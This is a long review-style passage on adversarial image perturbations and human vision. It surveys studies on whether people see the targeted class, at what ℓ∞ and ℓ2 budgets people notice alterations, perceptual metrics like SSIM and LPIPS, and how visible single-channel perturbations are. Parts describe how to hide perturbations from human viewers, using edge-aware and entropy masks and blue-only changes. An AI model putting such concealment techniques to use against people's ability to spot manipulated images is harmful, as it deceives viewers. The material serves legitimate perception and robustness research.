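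The targeted attacks are a better test of whether people saw something new, because an attack could produce the 90% figure just by making the animal unrecognisable. At ℓ2 = 30, people chose the intended animal 60% of the time. Random guessing among nine buttons would give 11%, and people who still saw the original animal clearly would pick the intended one even less often. Targeted attacks on the standard model had no effect on people's choices.

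Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also tried blending each photograph with a random picture of the intended animal, as far as the budget allowed. At a budget of 30, the second picture can typically make up just under a quarter of the blend. The blending did not make people choose the intended animal any more often. Changes made using robust networks were much more effective at the same budget, presumably because they altered the parts of the picture that matter most for recognising an animal.

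More adversarial training did not always help. The model trained at a budget of 1 had less effect on people, and the one trained at 10 needed slightly larger changes than the one trained at 3. To make people choose the intended animal 10% of the time, the models trained at 3 and 10 needed ℓ2 budgets of about 9 and 11, against 47 for blending. (The researchers' figure for the model trained at 1 is 196, far above the largest budget they tested, so these numbers are rough.)

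The short exposure probably isn't responsible for the result. Disruption was similar in follow-up experiments in which the photographs appeared for 100 to 800 milliseconds with no masking pattern afterward. The effect also extended to other starting pictures. At ℓ2 = 30, people chose the intended animal 51% of the time for pictures of the same nine kinds of animal from another source, and 55% of the time for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media.

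They chose it 70% of the time when the attack started from pure random noise, but the researchers note that these pictures were often unconvincing for some animals. Noise contains no other animal, so a participant with nine buttons may press "bird" because of a weak hint of one, without thinking that the picture looks much like a bird. The percentages therefore measure which of nine answers fits best, and some of the people behind the 60% may have had similar doubts.

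This experiment also allowed much larger changes than the paired comparisons. An ℓ2 norm of 30 allows a change of about 20 steps in every colour value, or about 62 steps in each altered value if the attack changes only a tenth of them.

Veerabadran and colleagues found an effect with networks chosen for accuracy, while Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found almost none with a standard model, probably because the first experiment was more sensitive. A paired comparison can reveal a bias of two percentage points. In a nine-way choice, people will usually choose the original animal over something that the perturbed image only slightly resembles.

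The 60% result doesn't show that robust networks categorize images as people do, because a network can mislead people by sharing only some of their cues, such as a snout or a fin. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures to make robust networks disagree, and the responses show how much the cues can differ. Even when all ten people who judged a picture gave the same answer, the networks that it targeted matched them only 45% to 55% of the time. The same networks matched people on 65% to 72% of answers about pictures made to target other networks.

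### The dispute over forced choices

Psychologists had already argued about what forced choices can show. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported eight experiments that recruited 1,800 people. Participants usually had to guess which label a machine had given each image. Most of the images weren't photographs with a bounded perturbation. They included abstract patterns that a network labelled "bagel" or "pinwheel", coloured static, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with misleading textures.

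Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed their data and calculated how often people agreed with the network on average.

| Images and choices | Chance | People above chance | Average agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 50% | 98% | 74% |
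| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 62% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Coloured static, eight images | 12.5% | 81% | 29% |
| Altered digits, nine digits | 11% | 89% | 16% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 50% | 87% | 73% |
| Rendered objects, two labels | 50% | 83% | 60% |

The two measures differ most in the test with 48 labels. Someone guessing at random on 48 pictures would match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of the people who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that this rule would put 45% of blindfolded participants above chance. The test had two versions, one of which asked what each picture showed. None of the 335 participants across both versions agreed with the network on half of the pictures.

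Average agreement was still above chance, and Dujmović and colleagues argued that people were making educated guesses from simple features such as colour. For example, a network labelled a picture of a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", which is an obvious guess among random labels. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, since all of these can contain a similar orange curve. Over ten such pictures, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with carefully chosen ones, where chance was 25%.

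People's agreement with the networks also depended on which images they saw. For each of ten labels, a separate group had picked the most and least fitting of five images to which a network gave that label with equal confidence. Agreement was well above chance for the most fitting images and below chance for the least fitting. In another experiment, the researchers generated their own static-like images, and agreement was no better than chance.

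Zhou and Firestone distinguished between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking that it is one. They had not claimed that people mistook the patterns for real objects. They also doubted that people could see a gibbon in the well-known panda photograph that a network classifies as a gibbon after a tiny perturbation. The two papers disagree mostly about how much evidence a weak resemblance provides that human and machine vision are similar.

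The 2023 experiments answer several of these objections. Both teams reported how often people gave the predicted answer, not just how many people beat chance. Neither result seems to depend on a few favourable pictures, because Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo chose their starting photographs at random, and Veerabadran and colleagues checked how the bias was spread across theirs. The flipped perturbations and the paired questions rule out a general preference for one kind of distortion.

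The problem of easy alternatives is only partly solved. Veerabadran and colleagues asked about two absent classes, using the pairs sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. A hint of fur or a straight edge could be enough to tell these apart, so the test doesn't show that people detected anything specific to cats. The task in the other study was harder because the options were the same nine animals for every picture, and fur alone would not separate a dog from a cat. But participants still had to choose one of the nine, and couldn't answer "none of these" or "can't tell". Asking people to name what they saw in their own words would be a stricter test.

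### Images between two classes

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tested whether people also disagree about images that neural networks classify differently. They generated digits with a diffusion model, steering it towards images that one network would classify as a 3 and another as a 7, for example, or that a single network would rate as equally likely to be either. Participants could answer with any of the ten digits. After excluding inattentive participants, the researchers had 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images.

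For close to 80% of the images, at least four in five answers named one of the two intended digits. Often nearly everyone chose the same digit. People agreed less in a smaller follow-up, which used generated pictures of animals from the same nine categories as Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo.

The researchers then adapted networks to individual people and tried to make images that one person would read as one digit and a second person as another. They tested 18 participants in pairs. The share of images on which the two people chose different digits from the intended pair rose by about 3 percentage points compared with the first round. Among those images, the share on which each person chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12 points. This suggests that an ambiguous image can affect people differently in partly predictable ways, which averaging across many people would hide.

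These experiments had no ε budget, because the diffusion model created new images instead of altering a given photograph by a limited amount. The results show that images on the border between two classes exist, but not how much an ordinary photograph would have to change to become one.

### Effects on the brain

A perturbation could also affect the brain without changing what a person reports. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) attacked networks that predict activity in parts of the human brain that respond strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. They had fitted these networks to existing brain scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs.

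At an ℓ2 budget of 5, about 3 steps per colour value on a 224×224 image, attacks on standard models greatly changed the predicted brain activity. Shuffled versions of the same perturbations had little effect. But an attack on one standard model rarely worked on another, even when both predicted the scans equally well. A perturbation that exploited something the models had correctly captured about the brain should have affected both.

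Models built on robust networks changed their predictions much less at this budget. When McNeal and Ratan Murty enlarged the perturbations until the predicted change matched that of the standard models, the pictures changed in recognisable ways. Attacks on the face region made parts of a picture look more like a face or less like one, and some attacks on the scene region turned people into background. These perturbations also transferred better between models. But the researchers did not show the altered pictures to people in a scanner, so the brain responses remain predictions.

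In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues measured real responses in the inferior temporal cortex of three macaques. This region is a late stage of the brain's system for recognising objects. On the first day, the monkeys viewed thousands of photographs, and the researchers fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the activity at about ten recording sites. Overnight, they used PGD to perturb new photographs so that the model predicted more activity at chosen sites and little change at the others. The next day, they showed the monkeys the original and altered photographs.

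The altered photographs had strong effects. One site normally produced 54 to 294 spikes per second in response to unaltered photographs, but averaged 514 when the perturbation targeted it. Across the main experiments, activity typically shifted in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations of the normal response to photographs, more than half the usual range. The unwanted changes were smaller, though larger than the model had predicted.

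Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible. They limited the predicted side effects on other sites, rather than the size of the pixel changes, so the result doesn't correspond to a particular ε. They also didn't test whether the monkeys saw anything different. They suggest that many patterns of activity in this part of the brain may correspond to much the same experience. If so, even a large change in neural activity is weak evidence that the apparent object has changed.

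### The gap at the usual ℓ∞ budgets

For full-size photographs at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, these experiments establish a small bias in paired choices but not a change of category. The stronger results at ℓ2 = 30 don't apply to those budgets, because a perturbation of that norm must change at least one colour value by 20 steps or more, which exceeds even the 16/255 limit.

The effect was weaker at an ℓ2 budget of about 9, which is closer to the usual range, and one answer in ten named the intended animal. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that size would change each colour value by about 6 steps, which is within 8/255. But an ℓ2 attack can concentrate its changes, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did not report the largest change to a single value. Their results can't show whether people would respond the same way to an attack strictly limited to 8 steps per value.

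The small biases also don't show that a change of category is impossible at 8/255 or 16/255. Veerabadran and colleagues chose their networks for accuracy, and robust networks are much better at finding changes that people notice as content. The missing experiment is to attack a robust network under a strict ℓ∞ budget and ask people what the resulting photographs show. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tried targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ limit and judged by eye that the effects were comparable to those of their ℓ2 attacks, though the pictures looked slightly less clean. They also found that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were significantly less effective for producing these effects than networks trained against ℓ2 attacks.

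The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 make it plausible that bounded perturbations could change the category people see in some larger photographs, but we can't predict from them how often this would happen. A 224×224 photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so a viewer has more evidence of the original object, but an attacker also has more room to draw a new one.

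## At what budget do people notice that an image has been altered?

People who are looking for alterations usually miss them at 1/255 and 2/255, begin to notice them between 4/255 and 8/255, and notice many of them at 16/255. These figures are rough. At 8/255, viewers caught about a quarter of the altered images in one experiment and more than 80% in another. The gap comes partly from how the researchers ran the tests and partly from the photographs and perturbations they used.

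### Five detection studies

Shah, Jain and colleagues ran an early test for *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), a study of networks that locate a person's joints in a photograph. They showed 36 people 31 pairs of pictures, with the original on the left and the attacked version on the right. Participants rated each difference 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible) or 3 (perceptible and annoying). The researchers then fitted a bell curve to the ratings to estimate how often people would notice a change.

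The published estimates are probably too low. They match the part of the curve above 2, but a rating of exactly 2 already meant that the person saw a difference. At 4/255 the estimate is 17%, but the average rating was 1.44, which is possible only if at least 22% of the ratings were 2 or 3.

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, showed Mechanical Turk workers one face at a time and let them answer that it was altered, that it was not, or that they couldn't tell. Eleven people judged each face, and the study scored the majority answer. This can make detection look easier than it is for one person. If each of 11 people is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. The study doesn't state the unit of ε, so its budgets can't be compared with the others.

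For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), Redgrave and Czajka surveyed 330 people about bird photographs. Participants first saw examples of clean and altered pictures, including one at 8/255 and one at 1/255. They then judged 50 pictures one at a time, five versions each of ten photographs.

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, showed 26 volunteers pairs of faces side by side and asked which one was perturbed. The volunteers could also answer that both were the same. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, asked participants to label 50 single images "perturbed" or "clean". Half of the images were clean.

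| Study | Task | Participants | Images | Budget and result | Chance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and colleagues | Rate the difference in a pair | 36 | People | Estimated to notice: 1% at 1/255 and 2/255, 17% at 4/255, 48% at 8/255, 78% at 16/255, 98% at 32/255 | None, because every pair differed |
| Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues | Judge one image, with a "can't tell" option | 110 per attack | Faces | Majority correct at ε = 16 (unit not stated): 55% to 95%, depending on the attack | About 50% |
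| Redgrave and Czajka | Judge one image | 330 | Birds, 224×224 | Usually missed at 1/255 and 2/255, noticed by a majority at 4/255, noticed over 80% of the time at 8/255 | The rate of false alarms on clean images |
| Xu and colleagues | Pick the altered image in a pair, or answer "same" | 26 | Faces | Correct: 35% at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255, 88.3% at 16/255 | 33% for random clicks, 0% for always answering "same" |
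| Zhao and colleagues | Judge one image | 10 groups | Mixed clean and altered | Altered images caught: 27.4% at 8/255, 42% at 16/255 | False alarms: 6.9% and 2% |

### Correcting for guesses and false alarms

Someone who calls every picture altered will catch every perturbation, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose people truly notice a share d of the altered images, and call the rest altered as often as they do clean ones. If H is the share of altered images that they call altered and F is the same share for clean images, then

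H = d + (1 − d)F, so d = (H − F) / (1 − F)

For Zhao and colleagues, this correction gives 22% at 8/255 and 41% at 16/255. The correction is small because their participants rarely suspected that a clean image had been altered.

That caution may also have lowered the detection rates. In signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, a viewer's suspicion varies by degree and is higher on average for altered images. The viewer answers "perturbed" when it passes a threshold. In the simplest version of the model, people with the same ability to tell the images apart, but a threshold that favoured neither answer, would have caught about 67% of the altered images at 8/255 and 82% at 16/255. They would also have called 33% and 18% of the clean images altered.

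Redgrave and Czajka plot the false-alarm rate, which is how often people suspected that clean bird images had been altered, but don't print a number for it. If it were as high as 30%, the corrected rate at 8/255 would still be at least 71%. At 4/255, the same correction would reduce a bare majority to about 29%, so that result depends much more on the false-alarm rate.

The three-way choice used by Xu and colleagues has a different problem, because every pair contained one altered image and "same" was therefore always wrong. Volunteers who saw no difference scored zero if they said so, but were right half the time if they guessed a side. The published error rate combines wrong picks with "same" answers, so it is consistent with a wide range of detection rates.

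At 8/255, volunteers noticed 61% of the perturbations if they never guessed, but only 22% if they always picked a side when unsure. At 16/255, the same two assumptions give 88% and 77%. At 4/255, volunteers scored 35%, which is close to what random clicks among three answers would produce, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the perturbations were indistinguishable in practice. They may well be right, but volunteers would also score 35% if they noticed about a third of the changes and answered "same" for the rest.

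*IAP* (2025) found that people scored far below random guessing on patches designed to be inconspicuous. It showed 28 people with a background in machine learning pairs of images in which one had a small altered patch. They could pick either image as the altered one, or answer that both looked clean or both looked altered. They correctly identified 4.2% of the inconspicuous patches, while random guessing among the four answers would be right 25% of the time. They identified 94.5% of the patches from an older method.

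### Why the thresholds differ

People noticed perturbations at 8/255 more often in the survey of single bird photographs than in the side-by-side test of faces, even though comparing an image with its original should make a perturbation easier to notice. Slight grain in a single photograph could come from the camera or file compression, but in a side-by-side pair only one picture has it. The layout therefore can't be the only influence on detection.

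Redgrave and Czajka made their task easier in other ways. Their participants saw each bird in five versions, so they could compare a picture with the versions they remembered. Four out of five pictures were altered, which would encourage a suspicious person to answer "perturbed" more often. Many bird photographs also have smooth, out-of-focus backgrounds, where noise is easier to see.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues used a more sensitive procedure in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019). Participants pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation gradually, could return to the original at any time, and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. On a photograph of a macaw, the typical participant noticed a PGD perturbation at a root-mean-square change of about 2 steps. On a panda, they noticed a one-step attack at an average change of about 4 steps per colour value. These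 thresholds apply to people who control the comparison, and someone scrolling past the same picture would probably miss such changes.

The screen also affects whether people notice a change. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), every participant rated images on a 27-inch monitor in the same room. Online studies have much less control over viewing conditions, although all the participants in the study by Sen and colleagues used a computer or tablet rather than a phone. When a device shrinks a large photograph, it weakens fine noise much more than broad patterns.

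People also differ in how readily they suspect an edit. Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, asked 127 people to rate from 0 to 3 how visible the alterations were in a mix of unaltered images and images attacked at about 13/255. The group with fewer people who had heard of adversarial examples gave higher scores overall, even to the unaltered images. Ratings from such a group are hard to interpret without unaltered images for comparison.

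Researchers who judge visibility by eye have no such check. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, for example, describes attacks on greyscale ballot marks as imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255. That may be true of those images, but people in the bird survey noticed most of the alterations at 8/255.

### Why equal budgets can look different

Texture hides noise because it already varies from pixel to pixel. Suppose neighbouring values in a patch of grass typically vary by 40 steps around their average. Adding independent noise of 8 steps raises the variation to √(40² + 8²), or about 40.8 steps, an increase of 2%. In a flat patch of sky, the same noise is the only variation. Similarly, in the face study, attacks seemed more noticeable on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin.

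How noticeable a perturbation is also depends on its shape. A change that rises by 8 steps over 100 pixels has no clear edge, and a viewer can mistake it for shading. The same 8 steps in a hard-edged block, or alternating from pixel to pixel, are easier to recognise as an alteration. This may help explain why Panebianco et al. found that images altered by SimBA-DCT, an attack built from smooth waves, received scores very similar to those of unaltered images.

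Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks by showing ten people 40 images, all altered at 16/255, but telling them that exactly half were altered and asking them to choose the 20 most suspicious. Participants chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. People found some perturbations much more conspicuous than others with the same budget, but these percentages aren't detection rates, because the instructions forced the average to be 50%.

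Some attacks also leave part of their budget unused. In the study by Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues, Square, the most noticeable attack, used its full budget on every image, while others stopped as soon as they fooled the network. At the same limit of ε = 16, Square's changes had an average ℓ2 norm of 11.6, compared with 4.4 to 5.8 for the other three attacks. The majority judged 95% of the images correctly for Square and 55% to 64% for the others.

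An attacker can use these weaknesses in human vision deliberately. Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, give each pixel its own limit,

size of the change at a pixel ≤ α · w

where α is the overall budget and w is the output of an edge detector, from 0 in a smooth area to 1 at a strong edge. A pixel with w = 0.05 can therefore change only a twentieth as much as one on a strong edge. They can also measure the change in CIELAB, a colour space designed to match perceived colour differences, because equal steps in red, green and blue don't look equally large.

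Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, use entropy instead of edges. For the area around each pixel, they calculate

S = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of nearby pixels with a given grey level. With logarithms to base 2, a patch with a single grey level has an entropy of 0, and one with 16 equally common levels has an entropy of 4. The attack then changes only areas with high entropy. This works because a classifier often depends less on where a feature appears than on how strongly it appears.

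An attack restricted to part of an image usually has to change the pixels there more. In one example, Göpfert and colleagues used random masks to limit which parts of the image the attack could change. When they reduced the mask's total strength from 43% to 4% of the maximum, the attack took 86 steps instead of 14, though the network ended up just as confident in the wrong answer. A well-hidden perturbation can therefore have a larger ℓ∞ norm than an obvious one.

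In a test of the entropy method, 35 people saw 240 pairs of images for five seconds each. A third of the pairs were identical, and participants almost always recognised this. They noticed a difference in more than half of the pairs with an ordinary attack but in fewer than half of those with the entropy mask. The masked images were still significantly easier to tell from their originals than exact copies were, so the mask made the changes less visible but didn't hide them completely. Both attacks continued until the network's confidence reached 99%, without a tight limit on ε, so the test doesn't show at what ε people begin to notice changes.

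### The case against pixel norms

In a study by Sen and colleagues, the typical participant noticed a change of 12 steps in a 101 by 101 pixel rectangle on a photograph of a cat, but needed 35 steps to notice a change in an 8 by 12 pixel rectangle. If people judged similarity by the ℓ∞ norm, every kind of perturbation would become noticeable at the same largest change.

A different norm might reflect the area changed, so the researchers also compared two perturbations that each altered 288 red values by the same amount. One scattered the changes across the cat picture, and the other placed them around the eyes. At any given strength, the two perturbations are equal in every pixel norm, including ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. But the typical participant noticed the changes around the eyes at 37 steps and the scattered ones at 62. Pixel norms can't explain this difference because they don't depend on position.

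Equally noticeable changes can have very different norms. On the panda photograph, the one-step attack became just noticeable at an ℓ1 norm (the sum of all the absolute changes) about 120 times that of 96 scattered coloured dots. This is enough to reject an exact rule linking the norm to what people notice. Among the measures tested, the ℓ3 norm came closest to people's judgements, but the study used only three photographs, and 42 of the 68 people recruited passed its attention checks, so it can't establish how the measures rank for photographs in general.

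A 2018 study by Sharif and colleagues found that people may classify two altered thumbnails differently even when both are equally far from the original in a pixel norm. Sen and colleagues point out that this tests a different kind of similarity. People can notice a change to a photograph that is much too small to make them name a different object.

The best norm for preserving an image's label can also differ from the best norm for predicting whether people will notice a change. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argued for the ℓ∞ norm because limiting changes in ℓ∞ is often better at preserving the correct label. In one example, a handwritten 7 and a 9 were only 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Noise that moves each of a digit's 784 pixels by about 29 steps has the same ℓ2 norm, but the digit would remain readable. In ℓ∞, the 7 and the 9 are almost as far apart as possible, while the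 noisy digit is close to its original. However, the ℓ∞ norm is a poor guide to whether someone will notice the noise.

### What SSIM and LPIPS add

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images one small window at a time. For matching windows x and y, the usual formula is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

where μ is the average brightness, σ² is the variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the result stable in dark or flat areas. Identical windows score 1.

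With the usual constants, independent noise of 8 steps lowers the SSIM score of a flat window to about 0.48. The same noise lowers the score only to 0.98 if the window already has texture that varies by 40 steps. SSIM therefore captures some of the masking that pixel norms ignore. But raising a whole flat window from 120 to 128 gives a score of 0.998, because SSIM is much less sensitive to a uniform shift in brightness. If many such windows form a large, faint letter, only the windows along its outline will score much lower.

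LPIPS runs both images through a trained network and compares the network's internal responses. It weights those responses to match people's judgements about which distorted picture looks closest to an original. This lets LPIPS react to patterns as well as to individual pixels. But neither measure has a fixed value at which people begin to notice a change, and a harmless two-pixel crop and resize can score higher on LPIPS than an attack at 8/255.

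*RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports both LPIPS and SSIM. A higher LPIPS or a lower SSIM means a larger measured difference.

| Budget | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

*RAID* doesn't describe any of these perturbations as imperceptible, because low measured distortion doesn't establish whether people can see the change. The distortion also varied widely between images. At 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS was 0.07, almost as large as the average.

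Human tests support this caution. Sen and colleagues found that neither SSIM nor distances inside a deep network matched the smallest changes people could notice, though they did not test LPIPS itself. In the face study, a dissimilarity score based on SSIM rose almost in step with the ℓ2 norm, so it added little information. It also put some attacks in the wrong order. The majority judged 82% of images correctly in a set of faces with an average dissimilarity of 0.062, but 95% in a set with a lower average of 0.052.

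### Clearer content and more artefacts

A larger budget lets an attacker draw clearer features, but it also allows more grain, stray edges and odd colours. People may notice an alteration at a different budget from the one at which the picture stops looking realistic.

The rating study by Fazlija and colleagues is closer to a test of realism. Each participant rated 106 images, including six attention checks (three severely corrupted images and three with written instructions), and did not necessarily see both versions of the same photograph. But participants rated how modified each picture looked, so their ratings don't show whether they saw a new object in it. Participants in the study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo chose an animal, which doesn't show whether they would have accepted the picture as a real photograph.

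Veerabadran and colleagues came closer to measuring both, because they had people judge class resemblance and, in a separate test, compare copies for distortion. But their perturbations biased people only slightly, and the less distorted of two copies may still look edited. To measure the trade-off, a study would need to show people the same pictures at several budgets and ask what each one shows and whether it looks unedited. At the same ε, pictures altered using a robust network might do better on both questions than those altered using a standard one, since more of the perturbation tends to form recognisable features.

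## How visible is a perturbation confined to the red, green or blue channel?

For the same change in colour values, people usually notice a perturbation most easily in the green channel and least easily in the blue. The gap depends heavily on the background and can reverse on a saturated blue surface. An attacker who uses only one channel also needs a larger budget to have the same effect on the network, which offsets part of the advantage of using blue.

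### Why green counts most

The retina has three types of cone cell, which respond mainly to long, medium and short wavelengths of light. We perceive brightness and fine detail almost entirely through the long- and medium-wavelength cones, and green light from a screen stimulates both. The short-wavelength cones, which respond to blue, make up less than a tenth of all cones and are missing from the very centre of the retina. A small change in blue therefore mostly tints an area, and fine blue patterns blur together.

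Image and video formats often use a brightness signal called luma, which weights the stored colour values roughly by how much each contributes to perceived brightness:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

| Channel changed | Change in luma for 8 steps | Steps needed to change luma by 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 2.4 | 27 |
| Green | 4.7 | 14 |
| Blue | 0.9 | 70 |
| All three, in the same direction | 8 | 8 |

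The last row shows the most that an attack at 8/255 can change luma. Attacks often raise one channel and lower another at the same pixel, so the effects partly cancel. Raising green by 8 while lowering red and blue by 8 changes luma by only 1.4. If each channel moves up or down at random, the typical change is about 5.3.

Luma also leaves out colour. Raising blue by 24 steps on a grey wall changes luma by less than 3, but the wall may look slightly blue.

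### The green patch

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) demonstrated the difference in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*. They took a plain 20 by 20 pixel patch of bright, saturated green (15, 240, 15) and made two copies. They added random noise of up to 15 steps to the green channel of one copy and the identical noise to the blue channel of the other. The noise is visible in the copy with the altered green channel but not in the other.

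This choice of colour greatly exaggerates the difference, because equal steps in a stored value don't produce equal steps in light. Under sRGB, the usual standard for screens, a stored value c between 0 and 1 produces an amount of light equal to

((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

except for very dark values (below about 10 of the 255 steps), which follow a straight line. The curve is nearly flat at the dark end and steep at the bright end. In the patch, green starts at 240, where a step adds a lot of light, and blue starts at 15, where a step adds very little.

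Relative luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. It is the sum of the red, green and blue light, weighted by 0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722. These weights differ from the luma weights because they apply to light rather than to stored values, and because luma comes from an older television standard. Raising green from 240 to 255 increases luminance by about 0.09. Raising blue from 15 to 30 increases it by about 0.0006, roughly 1/155 as much. The weights account for a factor of only about 10, and the positions of the values on the curve account for the rest.

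People respond to relative differences in brightness more than to absolute ones, so the next table gives each change as a percentage of the background's luminance.

| Background (red, green, blue) | 15 more steps of red | 15 more steps of green | 15 more steps of blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturated green (15, 240, 15) | 0.3% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Mid-grey (128, 128, 128) | 6% | 19% | 2% |
| Saturated blue (15, 15, 240) | 3% | 9% | 14% |

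As a rough guide, people can see an edge in good conditions when the luminance of its two sides differs by about 1%. Blue noise changes the luminance of the green patch by far less than that. On mid-grey the change is slightly above 1%, so a careful viewer might just see the strongest noise and might also notice the tint. Green noise should be much more obvious on mid-grey. On a saturated blue background, blue noise changes the luminance more than green noise does, although the eye's poor resolution for blue may still hide some of the colour variation.

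Zhao, Liu and Larson say their approach helps most in smooth areas of saturated colour and may make little difference when the perturbation is small. Their patch shows that equal changes in two channels can look very different, but it is a poor guide to how different they look in an ordinary photograph.

### Blue noise in real pictures

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Full RGB Just Noticeable Difference (JND) Modelling*, tried to estimate how much noise each channel of each pixel can hide. They trained a network to add noise in proportion to the detail in a photograph while keeping several automatic quality scores high. The network put the most noise in blue, less in red and the least in green. In some pictures the gap between channels reached about 9 decibels, so the noise in one channel was 2.8 times as strong as in another. The luma weights alone would suggest a factor of about 5 between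 blue and green.

These thresholds come from a model, and the accompanying human test doesn't confirm them. In that test, 23 people preferred the network's noisy pictures to those made by four earlier methods with the same total noise. But the noise was about ten times the network's estimate of the threshold, so it was plainly visible. Participants also never saw noise in one channel alone.

*Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct human evidence. The method adds fine blue stripes to faces in a video. If someone later runs the video through face-swapping software, the stripes turn into obvious purple and yellow blotches. Forty people on Mechanical Turk watched videos from a set of 400 and judged whether each one looked suspicious or fake. They flagged 3.26% of the videos with blue stripes and 0.80% of the untouched ones. Applying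 the previous section's correction for false alarms gives a detection rate of about 2.5%.

The stripes were fairly strong. The protected videos had an average PSNR (a measure of pixel error in decibels) of 30.5. If Hu and colleagues calculated it over all three channels, the root-mean-square change was about 7.6 steps per colour value, or about 13 steps per blue value, since only blue changed. The overall change is close to that of an attack on all channels that uses its full budget of 8/255.

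Changing only the blue channel wasn't enough to hide the stripes, as measured by LPIPS. An early version of the method, which also changed only blue, scored 0.11. Versions that concentrated the stripes in textured areas and on faces scored about 0.2. These scores fall between the *RAID* averages for ordinary attacks at 8/255 and 16/255. The score fell to 0.016 only when the researchers added penalties for visible stripes and colour casts, and to 0.004 after two further refinements. The second refinement limited LPIPS directly, which partly explains the low final score.

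The low detection rate therefore applies to carefully tuned blue stripes in video, shown to viewers who were looking for fakes. People comparing a still frame with its original would probably notice more. The study didn't test red or green stripes, so it can't show how much the choice of channel helped. It also doesn't establish a safe ε for blue, because the method strengthens the stripes in fast-moving areas after applying its ε limit.

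### What the restriction costs the attacker

Confining PGD to one channel is easy. At every step, the attacker sets the changes in the other two channels to zero. To first order, moving every permitted colour value by ε in its most effective direction raises the loss by

ε · Σ |gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the gradient for colour value i and the sum covers only the permitted channels. Suppose those channels contribute a share s of the total over all three. To match an unrestricted attack with budget ε, the restricted attack then needs a budget of ε/s. If the three channels matter equally, s is 1/3 and the budget triples. (With an ℓ2 budget, the same reasoning gives a factor of √3, or about 1.7.)

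An attack on one channel therefore needs 24 steps to match an attack on all three at 8.

| Attack | Largest change in luma |
| --- | --- |
| All channels at 8 steps | 8 |
| Red only at 24 steps | 7.2 |
| Green only at 24 steps | 14.1 |
| Blue only at 24 steps | 2.7 |

Restricting the attack to green makes it more visible for the same effect on the network, and restricting it to red makes little difference. Restricting it to blue changes the image's brightness clearly less than using all three channels, even if blue needs the full 24 steps to have the same effect, but it also produces a stronger tint.

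The advantage of a blue-only attack depends on how much the network uses blue. If s is blue's share of the gradient total, the attack changes luma by up to 0.114ε/s, which is less than ε as long as s is above 11.4%. At a share of 10% and ε = 8, blue would need to change by 80 steps and could change luma by about 9. The break-even share is higher, at about 17%, when the comparison is with an unrestricted attack whose channels move up and down independently.

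The assumption of equal shares is only a convenience. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compares gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for two robust models. One was trained adversarially, and the other was trained on unaltered images with a penalty on large gradients. The adversarially trained model had many more gradient entries close to zero, and nearly all of the difference was in the green channel. Entries close to zero add little to the sum, however, so this doesn't show each channel's share.

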